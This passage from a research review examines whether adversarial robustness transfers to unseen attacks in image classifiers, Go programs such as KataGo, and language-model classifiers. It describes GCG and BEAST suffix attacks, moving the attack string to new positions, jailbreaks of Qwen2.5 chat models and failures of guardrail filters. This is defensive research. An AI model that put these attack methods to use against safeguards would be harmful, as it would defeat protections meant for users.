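| ConvNeXt-T | 29 million | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 75.9% | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| ViT-S | 23 million | 72.6% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| ViT-B | 87 million | 76.3% | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |

The larger network is nearly 7 points more accurate against L∞ attacks in both architectures. In the ViT, most of this gain carries over to the other norms, with accuracy rising by 5.9 points for L2 and 5.4 for L1. In the ConvNeXt, L2 accuracy rises by only 0.7 points and L1 accuracy falls by 1.2. Accuracy on unaltered images rises by a similar amount in both architectures, so it cannot explain the difference. Greater size can evidently improve transfer in some networks, but it does not always do so, even when it improves L∞ accuracy.

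### Scaling to a billion parameters

These networks all trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained on far more images, using a method called AdvXL. Their largest network, ViT-g, has about 1 billion parameters and trained mainly on DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web.

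Most of these images have no class label. AdvXL therefore uses a text encoder, a network that converts captions into lists of numbers and stays fixed during training. AdvXL trains the image network to give each image a list that is closer to its own caption's list than to those of the other captions in the batch. The inner attack alters the image to weaken this match, within an L∞ limit of 4/255.

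Ordinary adversarial training at this scale would take about 20 times as much computation as AdvXL, which saves most of it by training in two stages:

- Pretraining uses small images and weak attacks. For the largest network, it covered 5.12 billion samples at 84 × 84 pixels, with two attack steps each.
- Fine-tuning uses larger images and three attack steps, but far fewer samples, with 38.4 million at 224 × 224 pixels and 6.4 million at 336 × 336.

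The short second stage is essential. In a test with a ViT-B on ImageNet, it raised L∞ accuracy from 39.3% to 52.5%.

The next table compares two AdvXL networks with an earlier ConvNeXt-L from Singh and colleagues that has 198 million parameters. All three networks were trained only on L∞ attacks.

| Network | No attack | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L, tested at 224 × 224 | 77.0% | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
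| ConvNeXt-L, tested at 320 × 320 | 78.2% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| ViT-H, AdvXL | 83.9% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% |
| ViT-g, AdvXL | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

ViT-g beat the best earlier L∞-trained networks by 11.4 points against L∞ attacks, 14.2 against L2 and 12.9 against L1. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that scaling up models, data and training together also protects against unseen attacks. But two other differences between the networks affect the comparison.

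Image resolution also affects measured robustness. Testing the same ConvNeXt-L on larger images raised its L2 accuracy by 9.2 points without further training. A 320 × 320 image has about twice as many pixel values as a 224 × 224 one, so an L2 budget of 2 allows an average change per value that is about 30% smaller. When Singh and colleagues increased the L2 budget in proportion to the image's width, the gain from higher resolution was marginal. The earlier L2 and L1 records came from the test at 320 × 320, so they had about the same advantage as networks that finished training at 336 × 336.

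The models also differ in architecture. The earlier L2 and L1 records belonged to a ConvNeXt, and ViTs seem to transfer better. Compared with Singh and colleagues' ViT-B, tested at 224 × 224, ViT-g scored 16.3 points higher against L∞, 14.1 higher against L2 and 14.6 higher against L1. Between these two ViTs, robustness to the other norms rose roughly as much as robustness to the training attack, although higher resolution probably raised ViT-g's L2 and L1 scores.

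### Separating parameters from data

Wang and colleagues trained ViT-H and ViT-g on the same data with the same schedule, so these two models give the cleanest comparison of size in AdvXL. ViT-g, the larger one, scored 1.2 points higher against L∞ attacks, 0.6 higher against L2 and 0.7 higher against L1. These gains are a small part of the total improvement, though the increase in size was also modest. The paper lists ViT-H at 304 million parameters, but that is the usual size of a ViT-L, and a ViT-H normally has about 630 million.

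Their other experiments separate the effects of model size and data more fully, but only for the L∞ attack used in training. They measured accuracy against 20 steps of PGD. Trained on ImageNet alone, ViT-B reached 52.5%, the larger ViT-L reached 54.7%, and ViT-H, the largest, reached 54.9%, only 0.2 points more than ViT-L. Adding ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many images, raised ViT-L to 56.1% with the same number of training samples, and longer training raised it to 58.3%. With both the added images and longer training, ViT-H reached 60.5%, 2.2 points above ViT-L.

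Larger networks therefore seem to need more data before their size is useful. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, similarly found on CIFAR-10 that adversarial training scales most efficiently when the network and the dataset grow at about the same rate, provided the generated training images are good enough. Tests that enlarge a network but keep the dataset fixed, as Singh and colleagues did, may therefore understate the benefit of size. More generated data can also cause problems. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, found that the loss oscillated when they scaled up adversarial training on ImageNet, and that this led to overfitting.

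Normal pretraining is a separate factor from the data used for adversarial training. Pretraining on ImageNet alone raised the L2 accuracy of the patch-stem ConvNeXt-T by 13.5 points. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K instead did not consistently improve L∞ accuracy, which changed by between −0.4 and +0.2 points in three tests. Singh and colleagues report no L2 or L1 results for the networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

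### Seen and unseen robustness across 706 models

A comparison of a few networks can depend heavily on their architectures. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 706 models, most of them adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 and 56 on ImageNet, against six attacks absent from standard L∞ or L2 training. One attack uses the training norm with a larger budget, and another uses a different norm. The others are ReColorAdv, StAdv and two attacks within an LPIPS budget, including LPA.

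Robustness to the training attack predicted robustness to attacks in other norms well, with a linear fit giving an R² above 0.7 in every set of models tested. L∞ robustness also correlated well with robustness to recolouring, but on CIFAR-10 it had almost no correlation with robustness to StAdv or LPA.

Even the correlation between accuracy under different norms is weaker among the best models. When Li and colleagues removed the less accurate and less robust CIFAR-10 models, L∞ accuracy became a worse predictor of L2 accuracy and of accuracy under recolouring. The remaining models came mostly from published work and used more varied training methods, which may explain the weaker correlation.

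Li and colleagues also fitted a line to the average accuracy under the six attacks and measured how far each model was above or below it:

```
effective robustness = average accuracy under unseen attacks
                       − ( a × accuracy under the training attack + b )
```

The constants a and b come from the fitted line. For L∞ training, a is about 0.47 on CIFAR-10 and 0.56 on ImageNet, based on the published figures. A model that is 10 points more accurate against the training attack is therefore normally about 5 points more accurate against the unseen ones. Extending the line to perfect L∞ accuracy gives only 52% accuracy against the unseen attacks on both datasets. This extrapolation goes far beyond the accuracy of existing models, but it suggests that better L∞ accuracy alone will not give broad protection.

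The table below shows three families of L∞-trained networks at different sizes. WRN stands for wide residual network.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Training attack | Average over six unseen attacks | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 60.9% | 33.6% | +0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 64.3% | 34.1% | −0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-106-16 | 415 million | 64.8% | 33.9% | −1.2 |
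| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 26 million | 32.0% | 13.7% | −0.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 45 million | 39.8% | 16.8% | −1.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 60 million | 43.6% | 17.2% | −3.5 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-S, conv. stem | 50 million | 52.7% | 26.9% | +1.1 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B, conv. stem | 89 million | 56.2% | 27.9% | +0.2 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L, conv. stem | 198 million | 57.8% | 28.0% | −0.6 |

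In each family, the largest network is more robust to unseen attacks than the smallest, but the gain is smaller than the trend implies. From ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, accuracy against the training attack rises by 11.6 points. Accuracy against the unseen attacks rises by 3.5 points, compared with the roughly 6.5 implied by the trend. The wide residual networks gain only 0.3 points against unseen attacks from an elevenfold increase in parameters.

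None of these families are ViTs, but Li and colleagues also tested Singh and colleagues' ViT-S and ViT-B with convolutional stems. ViT-S averaged 25.4% against the six attacks and ViT-B 29.0%, about the increase that the line implies. The comparable step from ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-B added 2.6 points, less than the 3.8 that the line implies. So the difference between the two architectures also appears with a wider set of attacks, though it is smaller.

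Extra data had a more favourable effect than size. Adding generated images to a WRN-70-16's training data raised its accuracy by 9.0 points against the training attack and 4.3 points against the unseen attacks, in line with the trend. Architecture made an even larger difference. A ViT-B and a ResNet-152 from the same study had similar L∞ accuracy (45.9% and 43.6%), but the ViT-B averaged 23.0% against the unseen attacks, compared with 17.2% for the ResNet-152.

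The training method mattered most. A wide residual network with standard adversarial training averaged 27.9% against the unseen attacks, while one trained with hypersphere embedding averaged 46.2%. Hypersphere embedding normalises the network's features and final weights. The two networks had almost the same L∞ accuracy, at 53.5% and 53.8%. However, Li and colleagues compared their main attack with AutoAttack only for norm-bounded changes, so gradient masking could explain part of the gain on the other attacks.

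### Large models without adversarial training

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) found a much stronger relationship between size and robustness, but it did not measure how adversarial training transfers. It tested 36 vision models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, none of which is listed as adversarially trained. They include large vision-language models such as CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with text, and the image features of PaliGemma, which also generates text.

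The attacks were black-box and had no norm budget. They fall into six groups:

- random changes of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- two kinds of geometric mask laid over the image
- manipulations with objects from COCO, another image dataset
- the image corruptions of ImageNet-C
- artistic renditions of the same classes

The attack success rate here is the share of images the model classified correctly before the change that it misclassifies after it, averaged over the six groups. For some attacks, Zimmerli and colleagues did not have the original images, so they estimated the rate from the drop in accuracy relative to a similar dataset.

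They report that ten times as many parameters reduces attack success by 13.4 percentage points on average, and ten times as much data reduces it by 3.2 points. According to their fitted line, a model with 100 million parameters has an attack success rate of about 34%, and one with 1 billion has about 21%, a relative reduction of nearly 40%.

Larger models in the sample also tended to have more training data (correlation 0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, ten times the parameters had an effect of 12.5 points, and ten times the data had an effect of only 0.5. This separates size from the number of training images, but not from architecture, image quality or training method, all of which differ between a ResNet-50 and a modern transformer.

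Comparisons within a model family are more informative. The four DINOv2 models were all trained on the same 142 million carefully selected images, and the larger ones were more robust. The largest had the lowest attack success rate of all 36 models, at 10.3%. Among CLIP models with the same architecture, more training data almost always improved robustness. But most CLIP models were less robust than their amount of data would suggest, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to the lower quality of web images and captions.

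These results concern how well models tolerate unusual images more than how well they resist an attacker who can optimise against them. DINOv2 lacked that resistance in the L∞ tests by Kang and colleagues. Like the ImageNet-UA results for undefended ConvNeXt networks, these results do not show whether adversarial training transfers better in larger models.

In a smaller experiment in the same study, Zimmerli and colleagues did train on attacked images. They fine-tuned three ResNet-50s for three epochs, with geometric masks over half the training images. The networks became more robust to masks with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not to masks in new colours. One of them, with 26 million parameters, came close to human accuracy on a ten-class test and performed similarly to a DINOv2 model with 87 million parameters. The test masks had a new pattern but used the training colours. The experiment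 did not include larger fine-tuned networks, so it doesn't show whether size would help robustness transfer to new colours.

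## Go programs trained against one attack and tested against new ones

Tests on images depend on disputable choices, such as how far an attack may warp a picture before it shows something else. In the board game Go, every finished game has a winner, and the rules fix which moves an attacker may make. The perturbation set is all legal play, so every new attack lies inside it. There is no perturbation budget, so researchers instead report how much computation went into training the attacker. The attack success rate is the share of games the attacker wins.

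Go also ought to favour the defender. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out that the best programs play far better than any human, and that resisting an attack does not inherently make a program worse at ordinary games. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), the world's strongest professional received a two-stone head start and extra time for a 2026 match against the program KataGo. The 2024 paper tested three defences on KataGo, which was the strongest open-source Go program at the time.

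### An attacker that amateurs can beat

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 × 19, and capture a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo is a Go program whose neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A tree search uses the network to look ahead, and the number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, which is called self-play.

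In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a much smaller network to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position, which helped it predict replies, but it had no access to the weights or gradients. Training began against weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

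The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by luring it into passing too early, which ended the game. A hard-coded rule about passing stopped this completely. Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the patched program and got an attacker that used a different method. This attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could escape by capturing the small group in time, but it typically rates its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before it loses the ring, often until one move before.

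This cyclic attack won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move. The attacker loses to amateurs, so it can't be winning through general skill.

### Training on hand-built positions

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more such positions. KataGo learned to handle these positions by playing on from them against itself.

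The table shows how attackers performed as this training continued. "Retrained", "Continuous" and "Big" are cyclic attackers trained after the defence began. "Gift" exploits a different weakness. The last column compares the total computation used to train each attacker with that used to train KataGo. The attacker's total includes the training of any earlier attacker it started from.

| KataGo network | Attacker | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation |
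|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | Original | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0% | 9% |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | Continuous | 4,096 | 3% | 11% |
| May 2024 | Gift | 512 | 0% | 4% |
| May 2024 | Big | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
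| May 2024 | Big | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

Each time, KataGo learned to beat the attackers whose positions it had trained on, then lost to a new one. Wu added positions from the Continuous and Gift attackers to KataGo's training in February 2024, and by May both had almost stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues then produced a new attacker, Big, by fine-tuning the Retrained attacker for 293 GPU-days (days of work for one V100 graphics processor), less than 1% of the 41,511 used to train the network it beat.

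KataGo's training used about 18,400 GPU-days between the start of adversarial training and May 2024. The seeded games probably took fewer than 100 of those GPU-days, if they used computation in proportion to their number. Comparing the attackers' computation with the full total therefore overstates how much went into the defence. The attackers used much more computation to find new attacks than Wu used to train against old ones, so the results may be weak evidence of what a larger defensive effort could achieve.

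### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

Tseng and colleagues used iterated adversarial training, starting from the undefended network of June 2022. In each round, the Go program played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then fine-tuned the attacker against the updated program. After nine rounds, they trained two more attackers, Atari and Stall, which had no access to the program's intermediate versions.

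| Attacker of the final program | Used in its training? | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eighth-round attacker | yes | 300 | about 3% | 22% |
| Ninth-round attacker | no | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Ninth-round attacker | no | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Atari | no | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Atari | no | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Stall | no | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Stall | no | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

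The program usually beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, including the original one, although it rarely reached a 100% win rate. The attackers searched with 600 visits, slightly more than the program's 512 in two of the rows. That difference doesn't explain their wins, because Atari and Stall still won more than half their games against the 512-visit program when they searched with only 64 visits.

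The defence seems to have worked against Atari and Stall when the program searched more. At 4,096 visits, they won only 4% and 5% of games, whereas the original attacker had won 97% against the undefended program. However, they had trained only against opponents using up to 512 visits, while the original attacker had trained against opponents using up to 131,072. The ninth-round attacker also trained only up to 512 visits and still won 42% of games at 65,536, so the program had weaknesses at high search levels that Atari and Stall did not find.

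When an attacker does poorly, it is hard to tell whether the program is robust or the attacker has got stuck in training. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the programs they trained on, but the ninth-round attacker beat every version of the program. The original attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked. A defence tested only against one of the stuck attackers would have seemed much more robust than it was.

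Repeated rounds of training gave useful protection against one unseen cyclic attacker, which is some evidence of transfer. This attacker, Continuous, had trained against a different KataGo network. It did progressively worse against the programs from the first four rounds, but later rounds brought no further improvement, and it still won 5% of games against the final program. Training on hand-built positions left the December 2023 KataGo open to another cyclic attacker. The attacker from the ninth round won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against that KataGo, despite never having trained against it.

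The nine rounds of training took 282 GPU-days for the program and 5,114 for the attackers. They also made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The undefended network won 66% of games against the final program when both used 4,096 visits, although both were far stronger than any human.

### Replacing the convolutional network

The third defence changed the architecture and used no adversarial training. KataGo's convolutional network processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that it learns a local method for determining whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch through self-play.

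Without training against the transformer, the original attacker won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of fine-tuning, a new version won 78% at 65,536 visits, where the transformer plays at about the level of the best humans. The fine-tuning took less computation than the transformer's training, which took 563 GPU-days, but the attacker's total training took 4.7 times as much as the transformer's.

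The transformer had only 16 layers, and a deeper one might do better. But it also misjudged rings on small boards, where following a group all the way round should be easier. In an 11 × 11 position that Black is winning, it gave White a 79.9% chance of winning at 512 visits. Changing one stone to break the ring reduced this estimate to 1.7%, which was about right.

As more training made the transformer stronger at ordinary Go, it also became more vulnerable to the original attacker. The vulnerability reappeared quickly each time Tseng and colleagues moved to a larger network. These networks had no adversarial training, so the results show only that size and skill by themselves did not remove the weakness.

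### New versions of the ring and a different weakness

All the successful new attackers except Gift used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. The attacker called Atari left many of its own stones open to capture on the next move, a state Go players call atari. A person could counter nearly all of these attacks with one rule, which is to capture the group inside the ring before losing the ring. The defended programs learned to handle the examples they trained on but didn't learn anything that general.

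The gift attack exploits a different kind of failure, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones in a position where it would then need to capture one back. That capture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, so an attacker's group that had seemed dead survives. Training on rings would not obviously have taught KataGo to avoid this mistake. Wu later found that older KataGo networks also misjudged such positions, so the adversarial training probably left an existing weakness in place rather than creating a new one.

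The cyclic attacks are therefore the harsher test of transfer, because practice with rings might have been expected to fix rings, though not every mistake in Go. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, could carry out some of the attacks without computer help. Pelrine imitated Big and beat the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits on the third attempt. Gift was much harder to imitate, and Pelrine succeeded with it only when KataGo had a single visit.

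### Differences from images and text

Tseng and colleagues argue that if robustness is this hard to achieve in Go, it will probably be harder in more open-ended settings. But Go is not easier in every respect. The image classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD held up fairly well against other algorithms searching the same L∞ set, while the Go programs failed against new attackers that followed the same rules.

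One likely reason is that attacks on Go programs take a lot of computation to produce. PGD takes so little that a classifier can be trained on a new attack for every training image. In Go, a single attacker can take hundreds of GPU-days to train and then repeats much the same strategy. The final program in the iterated experiment had trained against only nine attackers, including the original. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, and they recommend finding ways to produce attacks with less computation.

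The cause of the weakness may also be specific to games. Both architectures failed, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program whose only opponent shares its blind spots is unlikely to explore positions that expose them. Image classifiers learn from labelled pictures rather than self-play, and they usually can't reduce their errors by searching longer, as KataGo can.

Success also means something different for attacks on language models. An attacker that wins 4% of its Go games is a weak opponent, but a jailbreak with the same success rate is a serious problem if the attacker can keep trying, because 100 independent attempts would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Language models also have no equivalent of Go's final score to settle whether a reply is harmful.

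### Results since the three defences

A network that combined convolutional and transformer layers resisted the original attack better than a purely convolutional one. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated the two types of layer and trained the network on a million human games. Their measure of how likely the attack was to succeed, calculated from 24 games by the original attacker, was 23.91% for this network and 70.44% for the purely convolutional one. This result is comparable to the old-attacker results above, where the defended KataGo networks also did well.

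KataGo has since moved to transformers. In *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, the Go analysis service AI Sensei reports stronger play and fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Those improvements are in ordinary analysis, and the self-trained transformer of 2024 became more vulnerable to the cyclic attack as its ordinary play improved.

Population methods change self-play by training a program against a varied group of opponents instead of only its latest self. Tseng and colleagues had suggested one such method, policy-space response oracles, as a possible remedy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this method and a league of competing programs in another two-player game. Both generally made players harder to exploit than single-player training did, but a newly trained opponent still learned to beat each of them more than half the time. For language models, *GPT-Red*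 (2026) reports that training attacker and defender together steadily improved robustness on held-out tests.

*GARIP* (2026) suggests that the right training method depends on the game. Its method ties a program to a running average during self-play, and it measures robustness by training a new opponent against the frozen program. The method made programs harder to beat in Connect Four and Othello, where ordinary self-play tends to loop, with each new strategy beating the last without general progress. It did not help in Animal Shogi, a small relative of chess, where ordinary self-play already converged. Go has at least one such loop: the cyclic attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. But KataGo never met that attacker in ordinary self-play, so it is unclear whether the method would help in Go.

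## How model size affects transfer in language-model classifiers

The effect of size is easier to isolate in language models than in image networks, because some developers release families of models that differ in size but share an architecture and training data. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained two families of models on text classification and tested them against attacks absent from training. Robustness transferred better in larger models when the attack string moved to a slightly different place in the text. Size did not affect transfer from one attack algorithm to a weaker one, and small models gained more than large ones from training on a weak attack.

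### Models, tasks and attacks

The main family, Pythia, has ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same roughly 300 billion tokens of public text. Howe and colleagues replaced each model's last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that chooses between two labels. The resulting classifiers have 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each model for three epochs on 20,000 examples of a task. They did the same with Qwen2.5, a newer and more capable family from Alibaba, and adversarially trained its models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Alibaba has not released the training data for Qwen2.5, and its models had several further stages of training, so Pythia gives the better controlled comparison.

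The table shows the six classification tasks and the lowest accuracy of the smallest and largest Pythia models on unaltered text.

| Task | What the classifier decides | 7.6 million parameters | 11.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% |
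| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| Harmless | In which of two conversations a chatbot is less harmful | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| Helpful | In which of two conversations a chatbot is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% |

The Harmless and Helpful tasks use the kind of human preference data that developers use to train chatbots. They are much harder than the other tasks, and even the largest Pythia model's accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

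All three attacks add a string of tokens to the end of the text:

- RandomToken draws ten tokens at random and tries again with new ones until the label changes or it runs out of tries.
- GCG, the gradient-based attack, optimises a separate ten-token string for each text, which makes it stronger than a version that looks for one string to use on many texts.
- BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time and keeps the seven most promising versions at each step. It does not use gradients, and it takes its candidate tokens from a small language model.

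The attack success rate in these experiments is the share of initially correct classifications that the attack turns into errors. It excludes examples the model already gets wrong, so a small model's lower accuracy is not mistaken for a lack of robustness. The attack strings should not change the true label. Two of the tasks guarantee this by design, and Howe and colleagues checked a sample from the others by hand.

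### Robustness before adversarial training

Without adversarial training, larger models were only sometimes more robust. On IMDB, ten iterations of GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on Spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one with 124 million, and on WordLength, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were more robust on Harmless but not on Spam. Howe and colleagues suspect that the small Qwen2.5 models learned some robustness from training text written by larger models, and that this was enough for an easy task like Spam.

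### The training loop

Adversarial training starts from these fine-tuned classifiers and runs in rounds. Each round attacks 200 training examples and adds them to a pool that also holds the attacked examples from earlier rounds. The model then trains on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and the rest from the original data:

```
attacked examples in the pool in round r  = 200 × r
attacked examples used for training       = min(800, 200 × r)
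unaltered examples used for training      = 1,000 − attacked examples used
GCG iterations in round r of R            = 8 + 56 × r / R
```

From the fifth round, the pool contains more than 800 examples, and the procedure favours recent ones and those with a high loss. The attack's strength increases over time from about 8 iterations to 64, because an attack of fixed strength would soon stop finding errors.

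The number of training rounds depends on model size, with 5 for the largest Pythia model and 60 for the smallest, so that total compute differs less between them. The smallest model therefore trains on a pool that grows to 12,000 attacked examples, compared with 1,000 for the largest. The attack also strengthens faster for large models. In round five, the largest model faces 64 iterations of GCG, while the smallest faces about 13.

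On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training reduced GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas in image classifiers adversarial training tends to lower it. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, although the faster increase in attack strength may explain part of this. They still needed more compute because each round takes more.

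Large and small models improved at similar rates against the attack used in training. Large models that started out more robust stayed more robust, but the gap did not widen.

### Transfer to more iterations and other algorithms

Robustness transferred at every model size when GCG ran for 128 iterations instead of 64, and the attack's success rate fell at similar speeds in small and large models. The larger Pythia models kept their initial advantage, while the Qwen2.5 models differed less from one another.

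Robustness to GCG also transferred to BEAST at every model size. Protection against BEAST was roughly proportional to protection against GCG and was still growing when training ended. BEAST uses a different search method and a longer string than GCG. But Howe and colleagues ran it with lighter settings than its developers had used, which made it faster but weaker, so this is only a modest test of transfer.

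The result is evidence against the simple explanation that the classifiers only learned to spot gibberish. GCG strings tend to be meaningless sequences of word fragments, while BEAST strings look more like ordinary text. Adding a BEAST string raised the text's highest perplexity, a measure of how surprising a passage is to a language model, in only two of the 21 examples checked. But the sample is small and the texts already contained surprising passages, so the classifiers may still have picked up on subtler oddities.

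When models were trained on RandomToken, the weaker attack, and tested on GCG, the stronger one, small models gained more than larger ones. GCG's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, while larger models improved little. Howe and colleagues suggest that small models rely on simple rules, so seeing many texts with unexpected endings is enough to improve them. Larger models already cope better with such endings and may need training against stronger attacks to improve further.

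The training schedule could also have contributed. With RandomToken, the smallest Pythia model trained for 250 rounds and the largest for 5, so the smallest model's pool of attacked examples was 50 times as large by the end. The models also started with different failure rates, and a model that fails under 95% of attacks has more room to improve than one that fails under half of them.

### Moving the attack string

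In the hardest tests, GCG inserts its ten tokens at a position that was not used in training. A classifier trained only on strings at the end of a text might learn to give little weight to whatever comes last. That would protect it against any algorithm that attacks the end, including BEAST, but not against a string inserted elsewhere.

The first new position puts the attack string 90% of the way through the part of the prompt that varies between examples, so on Spam the last tenth of the email follows the string. Large Pythia models kept most of their robustness. Small ones improved more slowly as training continued, and some stopped improving.

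No model of any size reliably transferred its robustness to the second position, the start of the text. This test has only one training run per model, because attacks at the start take much more compute. In Pythia and Qwen2.5, the computation for each token depends only on the tokens before it, so an attacker who puts the string at the end can save the computation for the rest of the text and reuse it for every new string, while each change to a string at the start means recomputing everything after it.

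The same property may help explain why transfer failed. A string at the end doesn't change the model's internal representation of the email, so a classifier can learn to rely on that representation and discount the string. But a string at the start can change the representation of every later token, so learning to discount the string itself would not be enough.

Howe and colleagues interpret the two results as points on a scaling curve, where larger models transfer robustness to attacks further from those used in training. If so, a model much larger than 11.6 billion parameters might also resist strings at the start of the text. But two positions are too few to establish a curve, and if strings at the start pose a different problem, a larger model may not solve it. Testing strings halfway through the text would help distinguish these explanations, since a gradual loss of robustness as strings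 move toward the start would fit the scaling curve better.

### How strong the evidence for a size effect is

The benefit of size depends on the task. On Spam, robustness transferred to strings placed 90% of the way through the text in every Qwen2.5 model, including the smallest (0.5 billion parameters), and in Pythia models of about that size. Only much smaller models failed. On Harmless, robustness did not transfer in a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Harder tasks may therefore require larger models for robustness to transfer to a new position, but increasing size beyond that point may add little.

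The classifiers are also least accurate on the Harmless task. A model that is right only 60% of the time probably makes many of its correct choices by a narrow margin, and an attack can easily reverse those. Excluding the examples it got wrong before the attack does not remove this problem. Some of the apparent difference in transfer between small and large models may therefore come from how well they learned the task.

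The training schedule also makes the plateaus harder to interpret. The smallest Pythia model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for only 5, so a large model might also have stopped improving with more training. But the large models kept most of their robustness after training on far fewer attacked examples, which makes their transfer more impressive.

Classifiers are a simplified stand-in for chatbots. An attacker only has to change one label to another, so success is easy to measure, whereas a jailbreak has to produce a harmful answer that is also usable. Howe and colleagues included one generative test, in which they used GCG to try to get Qwen2.5 chat models to answer harmful questions they had refused. Larger models were consistently more robust. But the models had only Alibaba's safety training and no further adversarial training, so the test does not show how robustness transfers.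 The smallest chat model also refused only 55.6% of the questions before any attack, compared with 98.1% for the largest.

Among the classifiers that companies use to filter harmful prompts, larger models are not always more accurate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared ten of these filters and found that the smaller model was more accurate in two families. ShieldGemma scored 62.4% with 2 billion parameters and 54.7% with 9 billion, and LlamaGuard-3 scored 59.9% with 1 billion and 48.4% with 8 billion. All ten filters did worse on new prompts than on prompts from public benchmarks, with drops ranging from 6.3% to 57.2%. Because the study tested finished products, differences in training could also explain the gaps between larger and smaller models.

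### Attack and defence compute

Howe and colleagues also compared the compute spent on adversarial training with the compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate. On logarithmic scales, the relationship for each model is close to a straight line:

```
attack compute = c × (training compute)^s
```

If the slope s were 1, doubling the training compute would double the compute an attacker needs to keep the same success rate. The slope was below 1 at every model size, so the attacker could keep the same success rate by increasing compute more slowly than the defender. With a slope of 0.5, for example, the defender would have to quadruple the training compute to double the attacker's. The slope was even lower when the attacker switched to BEAST or moved the GCG string to 90% of the way through the text, because part of the training went into resisting an attack that nobody was using. The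 slope was not estimated for strings at the start of the text, but robustness hardly transferred to them, so more training would presumably add very little to the compute the attacker needs.

At any given amount of adversarial training, larger models take more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues conclude that defence could eventually require less compute than attack if this trend continues. Their main evidence comes from the Spam task and the same GCG attack that they used in training, so the projection is weaker for unseen attacks. They also compare the compute needed to attack one text with the compute needed to train the model once, so the balance would be very different for an attacker who needs thousands of successes than for one who needs a single success.

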